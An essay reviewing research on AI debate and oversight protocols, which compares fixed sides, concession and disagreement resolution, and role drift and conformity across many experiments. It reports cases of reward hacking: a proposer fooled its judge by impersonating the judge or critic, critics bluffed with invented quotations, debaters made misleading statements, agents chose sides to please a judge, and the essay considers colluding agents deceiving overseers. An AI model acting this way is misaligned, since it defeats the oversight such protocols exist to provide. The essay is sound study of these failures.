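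The persistent critic was also useful. Without one, the proposer learned to fool the judge, often by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its accuracy fell during training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

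### What a judge learns from a critic that never agrees

An advocate can stay on its assigned side and still give the judge little information. Suppose half of all solutions are wrong. If a critic objects to 90% of the wrong solutions and 10% of the right ones, a solution it objects to has a 90% chance of being wrong. If the critic objects to everything, that chance stays at 50%. The judge then has to work out whether the objection is sound, which is the kind of work a weak judge needs help with.

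That first signal may be most of what a critic contributes. Elasky and colleagues, whose critic was free to agree, found that the benefit came mainly from its opening stance. Later rebuttals made the verdict neither better nor worse. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A critic trained to object every time no longer passes that ability on to the judge, because it takes the same stance whether the solution is right or wrong.

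The trained Google DeepMind model learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so. When rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its verdict. A critic may therefore recognize that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince the judge.

Bad objections can also make a judge doubt good ones. The critics in Arcadia Alignment's experiments had to write without reasoning privately first, and they often announced several supposed flaws that turned out not to be real, so the judge had reason to distrust them by the time they reached a real one.

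Models that hold their positions more firmly can also argue more misleadingly. GPT-5, which never conceded to the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment, made misleading statements in 84% of the conversations in which it defended a false answer, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. Human raters often disagreed about what counted as misleading, which makes this difference less certain. Both models made false statements in nearly all of these conversations.

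An agent's belief in its side affects how well it argues, even if it never abandons that side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded how four models answered 145 questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and then had them debate both sides. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it gave higher ratings to those against the model's own view, especially for clarity and relevance. Carro and colleagues also described to the models a judge likely to disagree with them, then let them choose a side, and the models tended to choose the judge's. An agent trying to win may therefore hold firmly to a position it chose to please the judge.

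An opponent can make up for some of these faults. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers required each copy to argue in line with its assigned general stance, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise settle on the same position. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. A single consultant did not help the judges, who were right 51.3% of the time before and 48.8% after. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

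The quality of the judge also mattered in the Google DeepMind training runs. When the researchers removed the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its answers to under fifty words, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem, often in bold type or capitals. The judge was easily swayed. Even so, its verdicts stayed closer to the truth over the course of training than they did without a critic. They stayed closer still when the proposer could reply, although the proposer also resorted to capitals and accusations.

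## The view that agents should be free to give way

According to the third view, fixed opposition is itself the problem. If two agents must defend opposite answers to the end, at least one of them argues for something false, perhaps knowingly. The judge, who needs help, has to settle every dispute, including those the agents could have settled themselves.

A debate published by Jiang and colleagues illustrates both problems. The puzzle was to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and to pick the intermediate result that the solution needs. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6 and had to defend it for five rounds. It never produced a valid equation that used 6, and in the fourth round it called its opponent's solution valid, objecting only that fractions made it complicated. The judge picked the right answer, but had to read ten speeches even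 though GPT-4o had almost conceded.

### From assigned sides to chosen ones

In the original 2018 game, agents could choose what to argue for. Later experimenters assigned the sides, partly to make sure that somebody defended the wrong answer, but models did not always keep to them. In 2024, researchers at New York University asked people who couldn't program to judge what a piece of code would output, while language models argued for the right and wrong answers. David Rein reported in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* that Claude 3 Opus refused to help when its prompt hinted at misleading the judge, and that on easy questions it sometimes argued for the right answer instead. One GPT-4 Turbo debater wrote that its own answer was implausible. The judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. Rein did not count the lower score against debate, because the models defended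 wrong answers too unconvincingly for the test to mean much.

However, a debater assigned a false answer isn't always lying. Carro and colleagues point out that lying requires the debater to believe its claim is false. A debater that sincerely believes a wrong answer may argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one. Even if lies are easy to refute, that then offers less protection against wrong answers.

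Kenton and colleagues (2024) moved partly away from assigned sides with "open debate", in which only one debater chooses its side. They compared it with open consultancy, in which a single agent argues for the answer it prefers. The model that chose, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, judges were slightly less accurate than in open consultancy when the chooser was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong. Because the chooser was usually right, open debate was no more accurate overall, but it was better at catching the errors that matter most for oversight.

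In open debate, one debater still could not choose its side. Kenton and colleagues suggested that future work let both debaters choose, even if they chose the same answer. Elasky and Nakasako did this in 2026, and they also let the judge declare both agents right or both wrong. They objected to assigned sides because they believed developers should not train models to argue deliberately for wrong positions. In the later proposer-critic design by Elasky and colleagues, agents also chose their sides, but they still could not change position once the debate had begun.

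### How disagreement resolution works

Jiang and colleagues removed that last restriction in a protocol they call disagreement resolution, which borrows from human mediation. Two agents first answer a multiple-choice question separately and explain their reasoning. If their answers differ, each reads the other's reasoning and looks for the crux, meaning the premise, step or subquestion that the dispute depends on.

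Each agent is prompted to list every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and to decide whose argument is stronger on each. The agent then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, writes out its reasoning again and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. The exchange stops when the agents agree, or after five turns. A judge then chooses the final answer and may reject an answer the agents agreed on.

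Jiang and colleagues compared this with debates in which the agents also started from their own answers but could not change them. The experiment therefore tests the effect of locking positions, not of assigning false ones. It used 620 questions on which exactly one of the two agents was right at the start. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 disciplines) and the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in many subjects). GPT-4o debated Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 debated Kimi K2 Thinking. Two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, judged the debates. The table gives the average accuracy for each method.

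| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger agent's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of benchmark, agents and judge, but debate was a weak baseline. Exactly one of the two answers to each question was right, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50% on average.

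In double consultancy, each agent made its case over five rounds without seeing the other's, and the judge read both. This scored 57.0%, so stopping the debaters from replying to each other would have removed about 60% of debate's deficit. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, double consultancy beat disagreement resolution, entirely because of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The evidence for letting agents concede therefore comes mostly from GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2.

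Always trusting the stronger agent would have worked slightly better than disagreement resolution, but a judge may not know which agent is stronger. To check whether the result depended on one agent being stronger, Jiang and colleagues drew a sample in which each agent was right about half the time. On that sample, disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons and scored above 50% in nine, so the agents were not just deferring to the stronger one.

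### When giving way beats fixed sides

The advantage of letting agents concede depends on how often their agreements are right. Suppose that a share T of disputes ends in agreement on the right answer, a share W ends in agreement on the wrong one, and a share D remains disputed, so that T + W + D = 1. Let q be the probability that the judge picks the right answer in a dispute. Ignoring the rare cases in which the judge rejects an agreement or picks an answer that neither agent gave, the accuracy of disagreement resolution is

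T + Dq.

With fixed sides, every case remains disputed, so the accuracy is simply q. If q is the same under both protocols, the difference between them is

T + Dq − q = T − (1 − D)q = T − (T + W)q.

This is positive exactly when

T / (T + W) > q.

The left side is the share of agreements that are right. So agents should be free to give way when their agreements are right more often than the judge's verdicts are.

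Suppose that 50% of disputes end in correct agreement, 20% end in wrong agreement and 30% stay unresolved, and that the judge is right 55% of the time. Disagreement resolution is then right in 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.55 = 66.5% of cases, compared with 55% when the sides are fixed. The agents agree on a wrong answer in 20% of cases, but 71% of their agreements are correct, which is higher than the judge's 55%.

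The assumption that q is the same under both protocols is doubtful. Disputes that are still unsettled after five turns are probably harder than average, so the judge may do worse on them. The disputes that agents settle are then probably easier, and the judge might have decided more than 55% of them correctly. Strictly, the agents' record should be compared with the judge's on the disputes the agents settle.

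In the experiment, the agents determined almost every outcome. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 607 of 619 completed exchanges ended in agreement, and the judge, which was supposed to check the agents' shared reasoning, accepted all but two of those agreements. A rough calculation from the published results suggests that 62% to 65% of the agreements were right, while the same judge was right in about 55% of debates. The condition for giving way was therefore met, though not by much.

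Agreements were unreliable on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Sonnet 4 began with the right answer on 63.6% of the questions it disputed with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o was right on the rest. After the two models talked, the judges' accuracy was about 38%, so most of the agreements were wrong. Debate did better, at 44.3% with Gemma as the judge. Jiang and colleagues call an agreement on the wrong answer an "agreement trap". They attribute the poor result to GPT-4o's readiness to change its answer, which let Claude decide the outcome, though Claude's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right on these questions.

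For the same reason, disagreement resolution should help weak judges most. If nearly every dispute ends in agreement, the judge's ability hardly matters, because two judges can differ only on the few cases still in dispute. In debate, a better judge raises the score on every case. With GPT-4o and Claude as the agents, disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges, and trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues also prove that consulting agents is guaranteed to help only if at least one of them is more capable than the judge. Otherwise, two poor agents might agree on a guess and the judge might follow them.

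Their main theorem states that letting agents concede is better when the judge is weak enough and the agents are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Let p be the probability an agent gives to the right answer, and let Z be 1 if it ends up choosing that answer and 0 if it doesn't. The calibration error is the average of the squared gap,

β = E[(Z − p)²].

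Jiang and colleagues claim that an agent with error no larger than β is wrong at most 4β of the time if it always chooses the answer it considers more likely. Two such agents would then both end on the right answer at least 1 − 8β of the time. A very weak judge of a debate is right about half the time, so giving way would be sure to do better than such a judge if 1 − 8β > 1/2, or β < 0.0625.

The proof doesn't support the first step, because it bounds how often an agent's choice goes against its own confidence, not how often the choice is wrong. An agent that is certain of a wrong answer has p = 0 and Z = 0, so its calibration error is zero even though it is always wrong.

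The agents also failed to keep their error below the required 0.0625. Their measured errors ranged from about 0.07, when they moved to the right answer, to 0.55, when they abandoned it. No agent could have met the condition in this experiment, because Jiang and colleagues converted low, medium and high confidence into probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. Even a perfect agent would have been off by 0.25 each time, which gives an error of exactly 0.0625. The theorem therefore does not establish that well-calibrated agents should be free to concede, or explain why these agents did better when they could.

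### Being allowed to agree and being pushed to agree

An agent can be free to concede and still maintain a disagreement, but telling it to reach consensus may make it drop a sound objection. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) separated the two approaches in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, where pairs of models looked for mistakes in GPT-4's work. In the competitive version, agents defended opposing positions. In the consensus version, they revised their answers towards agreement. In the collaborative version, they supplied missing evidence and accepted each other's correct points, but could leave disagreements for the judge.

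With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the collaborative version scored 83.5 out of 100 on a measure that gives extra weight to finding every mistake. The consensus version scored 82.1 and the competitive one 62.1, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0. Most of the benefit therefore came from dropping the competition, and keeping disagreements visible added little. When a weaker model, Mistral Small, replaced Llama, the consensus version fell to 76.9 and the collaborative one to 79.4, both below GPT-4o-mini alone. In the consensus version, strong agents tended to abandon correct judgements to match weak partners.

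Chen and colleagues also argue from game theory that competition alone can't guarantee any benefit. Two debaters who care only about winning can settle into messages that carry no information about the truth, which a sensible judge will ignore. This is a fair warning about the worst case, but their proof that collaboration is better compares the worst stable outcome of competition with the best stable outcome of collaboration. They also define the collaborative agents' reward as the amount of information they give about the right answer, which assumes the honesty an overseer most wants to secure.

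### If the agents may not be honest

The main experiment leaves out some of the most important cases for oversight. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which one agent was right, so the results don't show what happens when both start with different wrong answers. Conceding can't help in that case, and agreement may make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. Debate may not help either. On coding problems where both agents were wrong, Elasky and Nakasako found that the judge reached the correct verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after separate consultancies. However, the benchmark was close to saturated, and later work moved to other problems. Jiang and colleagues' experiment also leaves out questions on which both agents start with the same wrong answer, because there is no dispute to resolve.

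Jiang and colleagues also assume that agents generally follow their instructions and reason reliably. They argue that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to an agent that is fundamentally dishonest. Defenders of debate can reply that opposing roles exist for this situation. An honest agent that is not allowed to switch sides can still fail to convince the judge, but a dishonest partner cannot talk it into endorsing a false answer.

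Suppose that, in the earlier example, a deceptive agent turns 20 of the 50 percentage points of correct agreement into wrong agreement. Only 43% of agreements are then right, and accuracy falls from 66.5% to 46.5%. Debates with fixed sides would still reach 55% accuracy if the judge did as well as before, though a skilled liar might mislead the judge too. Two dishonest agents could do more damage by immediately agreeing on a false answer, especially with a judge that accepts nearly every agreement.

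In a related argument about consultancy, Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, says he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who saw only one might accept it, but seeing both would force the judge to compare them. If the agents agree, the judge can no longer make that comparison.

Debate's defenders can also cite formal results. Elasky and colleagues describe one in which an honest debater needs only a modest (polynomial) amount of computation, and a dishonest opponent gains nothing from having exponentially more. But Kenton and colleagues note that the guarantees hold only once training with the judge's verdicts has converged. Experiments on models that were only given instructions, including those of Jiang and colleagues, don't test those guarantees.

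Fixed opposition also requires some cooperation from the agents. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists, among the limitations of simple debate, the assumption that both debaters will faithfully oppose each other. Two agents trying to deceive the judge could keep their official positions while one of them deliberately argued badly.

Jiang and colleagues ran the closest test of how agents resolve disagreements under pressure, a small one using 126 GPQA questions. In one condition, an agent wrote up to four versions of each message and sent the one most persuasive to its partner's model, whether or not it was true. In another, the researchers instructed an agent to seek agreement and make its partner feel validated. Accuracy ranged from 66.7% to 71.4% with these changes and was 67.5% without them. This is mildly reassuring about persuasive or agreeable agents, but none of the agents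 was trying to get a false answer accepted.

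## Whether length, the model or the setting decides

If roles weaken simply because a conversation goes on, every debate format has a limit on its useful length. If the model or the setup is the cause, designers can choose a better one. Echoing began near turn 8, but many deals were closing by then. Advisors conceded more often in later conversations, but those conversations also had more disagreement. A test that better separates these causes would use assigned sides, many turns and several models.

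### Twenty turns with assigned sides

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* comes closest to such a test. In June 2026, Ting-Wen Ko and Jonas Geiping reported having pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics, such as the death penalty and free college, for 20 turns. One agent was the supporter and the other the opposer. Each received reasons for its side and was told that it "intrinsically" believed them. The agents were asked to make thoughtful contributions to an online forum. They had no instructions to win, rebut each other or keep their positions, so their roles were weaker than in a debate before a judge.

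The main comparison covered seven models, most of them small and inexpensive, in self-play and in 17 mixed-play pairings. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1 and models from the Gemini, Qwen and Nemotron families. After every turn, each agent rated six statements, such as that free college would reduce student debt, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) in a questionnaire its partner didn't see. A version about how correct each statement was, instead of what the agent thought of it, gave very similar results.

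Over twenty turns of mixed-play, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward the neutral midpoint in both roles. Some GPT opposers became more supportive. Grok kept a strongly supportive stance throughout.

Grok's firmness may not have been obedience to its role. When Ko and Geiping let copies of a model discuss the topics without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level. Grok leaned toward support, and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint. Grok may simply have kept the opinion it would have expressed anyway. A better measure of whether a model follows its role is the gap between its scores on the same topic in the two roles,

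G(t) = x_supporter(t) − x_opposer(t),

where x is the model's support for the proposal after turn t. A model that scores 4.5 in both roles from start to finish is perfectly steady, but its gap is zero because the role has no effect. A model that starts at 4 as supporter and 2 as opposer, and ends at 3.5 and 2.5, has lost half of its gap.

The messages changed more uniformly than the questionnaire answers. A judge model scored how far each message agreed with the one before it, from −1 for outright rejection to 1 for full endorsement. The average rose from 0.279 in the opening turns to 0.688 in the last few, while rebuttals fell from 15.7% to 6.1% of the argumentative content. Even Grok's agreement score rose from −0.12 to 0.36, so it contested its partners' messages less even though its questionnaire answers remained stable.

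In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and a Gemini model ended up calling each other's commitment inspiring. In a debate about phones in schools, Claude Haiku commented that the argument had stopped and questioned whether the agents had "actually stress-tested this consensus". Gemini praised the remark and began commenting on the conversation too.

If agents agree more at turn 20 than at turn 2, they may have run out of objections, so the increase doesn't show that length is the cause. The GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models repeated much of their wording. On a scale where 1 means two consecutive messages have the same wording, they levelled off between 0.67 and 0.85, while Grok and Claude reached only about 0.2. A twenty-turn debate in which the agents mostly repeat themselves contains far fewer than twenty turns of argument.

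### What the distance between messages measures

Most of the study's other results concern the content and wording of messages, not positions. Ko and Geiping converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, so that messages with similar content lie close together. They then compared where each model's final message fell after self-play and after mixed-play. Write s_A and s_B for the final messages of models A and B after each has talked to its own copy, and m_A and m_B for their final messages after talking to each other. Pair contraction is

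C = 1 − ‖m_A − m_B‖ / ‖s_A − s_B‖,

where ‖ ‖ stands for distance. If two models end 10 units apart after self-play and 8 units apart after mixed-play, the contraction is 20%. The average over the 17 pairings was 23.6%. It ranged from −1.3% for Grok and Gemini, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

Contraction doesn't show that two agents moved closer during their debate, because it is measured against other debates, not against their own first messages. Part of it may also be trivial, since the mixed-play messages come from a single conversation and the self-play messages come from two separate ones. Two agents in the same conversation would mention the same details whether or not they agreed.

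Partnerward pull measures how far a model moves from its own self-play endpoint in the direction of its partner's:

α_A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖².

A value of 0 means no movement in that direction, and 1 means movement equal to the distance between the two endpoints. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.665, although nano had only GPT-4o mini as a partner. Ko and Geiping conclude that some models are much more malleable than others.

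These numbers are easy to overread, because the messages also moved sideways. If δ is the sideways movement, as a fraction of the distance between the endpoints, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance that remains to the partner's endpoint:

√((1 − α)² + δ²).

Grok ended about as far from its partners' usual endpoints as it did after self-play, even though its average pull (α = 0.517) suggests that it went halfway to its partners. Combining that pull with its average δ of 0.888 gives a distance about 1.01 times the self-play distance. For GPT-4.1 nano, the ratio is about 0.86, so it did end up closer. The calculation is rough because it uses averages, but it suggests that a pull of 0.5 can reflect ordinary variation between conversations as much as a partner's influence.

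A low pull doesn't mean that a model kept its role either. Claude Haiku resisted its partners by continuing to write in its usual way, which included stepping out of the debate to comment on it.

Text similarity is even harder to interpret in *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025). Two copies of a small Llama model discussed 362 topics from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. One played an evidence-driven analyst and the other a values-focused ethicist, but neither was assigned a side. Reza scored the similarity of their final positions by comparing the directions of the lists of numbers representing them, with 1 meaning the same direction. The average was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. Reza interprets this as a tendency toward consensus that deepens with longer discussion, but the difference is only about a seventh of the standard deviation between debates.

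It is also doubtful that the score measures agreement. "The bridge should reopen" and "The bridge should stay closed" concern the same subject in nearly the same words, so a program that compares texts may score them as similar. Reza reports no scores for pairs of statements known to disagree, so we can't judge how high 0.880 is. Reza gives a debate about whether film critics judge by ideology as an example of polarisation, yet it ended at 0.770. The agents also had no opposing sides to begin with, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that they had abandoned one.

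Reza's other experiment is better evidence about the setting. Two copies of gpt-oss-20B, both told to be contrarian, debated for five rounds, and many debates ended with similarity scores between 0.3 and 0.7. When the moderator was told to build consensus instead of staying neutral, the scores rose. The models and the number of rounds were the same, so the moderator's instructions made the difference, at least to the wording.

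*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) describes a similar contrast with assigned positions. Most models kept their opposing stances over five turns, and many almost never departed from them. When the agents also had a past or future relationship that gave them reason to align, some models abandoned their assigned stance in nearly every run. This is good evidence that five turns alone usually don't make agents abandon opposing stances, but it doesn't show what happens after twenty.

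### Movement without a partner

Agents that change position during a debate might have done so even without an opposing side. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), groups of six agents played Korean citizens discussing public policy. Each agent began from its own answer to a survey question, and each group started with three agents on each side. Over three rounds, between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides.

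In a control condition, each agent wrote the same number of messages but saw only its own. With five of the six models tested, the groups ended with nearly the same average split as when agents could read one another's messages. Asking the survey question again without any discussion changed 16% of answers in the main model, GPT-6 Sol, and between 5% and 30% across the six. Average splits can hide changes that cancel out, and a closer comparison showed that reading the others' messages had a small effect, equal to about a third of an agent per group.

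Wan and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents lost facts mostly when they read one another's posts. An agent may therefore change its position and drop its evidence for different reasons, and a single measure of "drift" would mix the two changes.

The most practical result is that agents changed sides far less often when a single line in the discussion restated their starting position. About half changed sides when nothing in the discussion stated it. The line reduced switching in every model and worked as well as a full opening speech, and it made little difference whether the position was the agent's own or an assigned one. This small change to the prompt mattered more than the presence of five other agents. The effect depended on the agent's own messages. When Jang and colleagues removed them from the context before asking the survey question, agents switched sides again, but removing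 an ally's messages had no such effect.

Three rounds are too few to show much about the effect of length. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models playing characters such as the computer HAL 9000 in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They point out that when two models talk to each other, the effect of length is mixed up with the effect of the partner. They therefore wrote or selected all the user's messages in advance, so the user's side could not soften in response.

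The portrayals became less faithful as the dialogues grew, and the models' answers came to resemble those they gave with no assigned character. The decline was steeper when the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when the user interviewed the character. Even the longest dialogues were well within the length the models could read at once, so the character description was always available to them. These results are the best evidence that a model can drift from its role without a responsive partner. But playing a character such as HAL is different from opposing someone, and few debates last close to 100 rounds.

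In the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, the share of a model's attention that went to its instructions fell mainly after its partner's turns. This suggests that the number of words isn't the deciding factor, because if the model spread its attention evenly over the conversation, that share would shrink with every word, no matter who wrote it. The model was old and small, but Leins and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which several kinds of models also became less compliant with their instructions over long conversations.

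The decline may not continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift levelled off in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, and that reminders could change the level at which it settled. If debates behave the same way, most of the decline happens early, and agents may keep their roles almost as well at turn 20 as at turn 10.

The other speaker's latest message may matter more than the length of the conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 characters. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the model's usual helpful self, a dimension which they call the Assistant Axis. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie near the assistant end, with bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other.

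Lu and colleagues then tracked the models, without an assigned character, through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with coding or writing, and moved away from it when the user was emotionally vulnerable or wanted to discuss AI self-awareness. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but for only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position.

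If the same is true of debaters, an opposer could soften after a compliment at turn 3 and return to its role after a sharp attack at turn 15. Nobody has tested this with assigned sides. The axis would be a poor way to test it, because an opposer that turned into a friendly assistant would appear to be returning to normal.

### Training a role to last

If length made drift inevitable, training couldn't prevent it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, worked with models that play patients, students and conversation partners. Without special training, a simulated patient with depression could become cheerful after a few turns. The researchers rewarded the model according to the share of its messages that fitted its description,

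K = (1/T) Σ J(P, r_t),

where T is the number of messages, P is the description, and J is 1 if a judge model finds message r_t consistent with it and 0 otherwise.

After training, a small Llama model was 58.5% more consistent in open conversation, 37.6% more consistent when playing a patient and 20.6% more consistent when playing a student. Its consistency stayed high in dialogues of up to 60 turns. The main test used the same kind of score as the training reward, which favours the trained model, though human ratings of ten dialogues also showed an improvement.

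Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may penalise justified changes of mind. In a debate, an opposer trained with it would keep its role at turn 60 but would also learn not to concede when its objection had been answered. Designers who want agents to give way to good arguments would need a judge that can tell a justified concession from a lapse in role.

Training a model to imitate someone well doesn't necessarily make the imitation last. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained three models on transcripts of court hearings, school boards and council meetings, then had them simulate the participants. A classifier accepted 51% to 61% of the trained models' remarks as the real speaker's, compared with 26% to 38% for models without this training. But training often didn't reduce how much this rate changed between the first and last tenths of a meeting. For one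 version of GPT-OSS-120B, the change rose from 2 percentage points before training to 14 after. The models could see only the last 1,024 tokens of the discussion (roughly 750 words), so a growing transcript can't have caused these changes.

Lu and colleagues tried to stabilise models without retraining them. Whenever a model's internal activity moved too far from the assistant end of the axis, they pushed it back to a set minimum. This reduced harmful replies to prompts that exploit role-play by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. The same intervention might pull an agent assigned to oppose toward the agreeable helper instead. Keeping that agent in its role would need a direction that represents opposition, which the study didn't look for.

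Designers can also control an agent's position from outside the model. In *Belief Engine* (2026), a separate program keeps a numerical stance for each agent and updates it as evidence arrives, and the model writes messages to match. One setting controls how readily the agent takes up new evidence, and another controls how strongly its starting arguments anchor its stance. When GPT-5.4-mini agents debated austerity, two open-minded agents reduced their disagreement, while two stubborn ones kept more of theirs. Because the designer chose this persistence, the result shows the effect of the settings rather than how a model would behave by itself.

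### A test that would separate the causes

The evidence suggests that length can weaken an agent's hold on its role, but at the lengths of most debates, the choice of model and the wording of the setup often matter more. None of these experiments varied length, model and wording together while holding the agents to assigned sides.

A test of whether length weakens opposition would need to give the opposer something to oppose at every stage. Otherwise, silence at turn 20 could mean either that the opposer had softened or that it had no objections left. The experimenters could insert a new error into the other side's case at turn 2 and an equally serious one at turn 20, then count how often the opposer points out each. This avoids the problems of measuring text similarity and compares each opposer with its own early performance.

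The opposer would also need different things to read between the two errors. In the live condition, it would debate another model. In the filler condition, it would read and answer unrelated material of the same length. Write O(n) for the share of errors it catches at turn n. The loss due to length is then

L = O_filler(2) − O_filler(20),

and the additional loss due to the exchange is

E = [O_live(2) − O_live(20)] − L.

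Suppose an opposer catches 90% of errors at turn 2 in both the filler and live-debate conditions, but at turn 20 it catches 80% after filler and 50% after a live debate. Length then accounts for 10 points of the loss and the debate for 30. A scripted partner that never concedes or compliments the opposer would show how much of those 30 points comes from the partner's softening.

Each model would have to argue both sides of every topic, because a model that already tends to argue against a proposal can keep attacking it without being assigned that role. The experimenters would also have to repeat the test with different instructions, including one that only names the side, one that tells the agent to win, and one that restates the position every turn. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, a single restated line changed the result for all six models.

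## Whether agents give way to reasons or to pressure

An agent that drops its answer during a debate may have responded to a good reason, yielded to pressure, or changed its answer on its own. Most experiments that try to distinguish these causes are multi-agent debates in which agents start with their own answers and are not told to defend a particular one, so the results are limited evidence about agents that are assigned a side.

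### Changes with and without peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers subjects from law to physics. They kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent and question. Each agent answered again in three calls. One call showed the agent only its own earlier answer, another added its four peers' answers, and the last added the peers' reasoning too. All three calls started from the same first answer, so a change in one could not affect the others.

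In 1,923 cases (37.0%), the agent changed its answer with no peer input. Comparing only the answers before and after a debate could have made many of these changes look like peer influence. In the 3,277 cases where the agent kept its answer when alone, it adopted a peer's answer 960 times (29.3%) after seeing only the answers. In another 487 cases, it kept its own answer after seeing only the peers' answers but adopted one of theirs once it could read the reasoning.

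| Type of change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peer input | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers were enough | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning was needed | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Hao and colleagues call the middle row strict conformity. This label is reasonable but uncertain, because an unfamiliar answer can prompt an agent to recheck its work and find an error. Some of these agents might also have changed their answers if the researchers had asked them a second time without peers.

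Changes that required reasoning did more harm than good, but many wrong agents had no right answer to adopt. Of the wrong agents that kept their answer when alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right. A fairer comparison leaves out agents with no right peer and adjusts for how many peers shared the agent's first answer. In that comparison, wrong agents that saw only their peers' answers moved to the right answer 33.1% of the time, and right agents moved to a wrong one 24.4% of the time. When agents also saw their peers' reasoning, the figures were 40.4% and 32.1%. Wrong agents were therefore more likely to correct their answer than right agents were to abandon theirs, but reading peers' reasoning increased both kinds of change about equally.

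The number of peers on each side mattered far more. Agents that alone had the right answer switched to a wrong one in 68.4% of cases after seeing the other answers and in 95.9% after reading the reasoning, though there were only 98 such cases. When three of their four peers agreed with them, agents with the right answer gave way in about 6% of cases in both conditions. Following a majority can be sensible if it is usually right, but on these contested questions the average agent was right only 36.9% of the time at the start.

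How often agents change their answers on their own depends heavily on the wording and the model. On another science test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its contested answers when alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could see its peers' choices. A control without peers therefore has to use the same model and wording as the debate.

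### Good reasons and plausible ones

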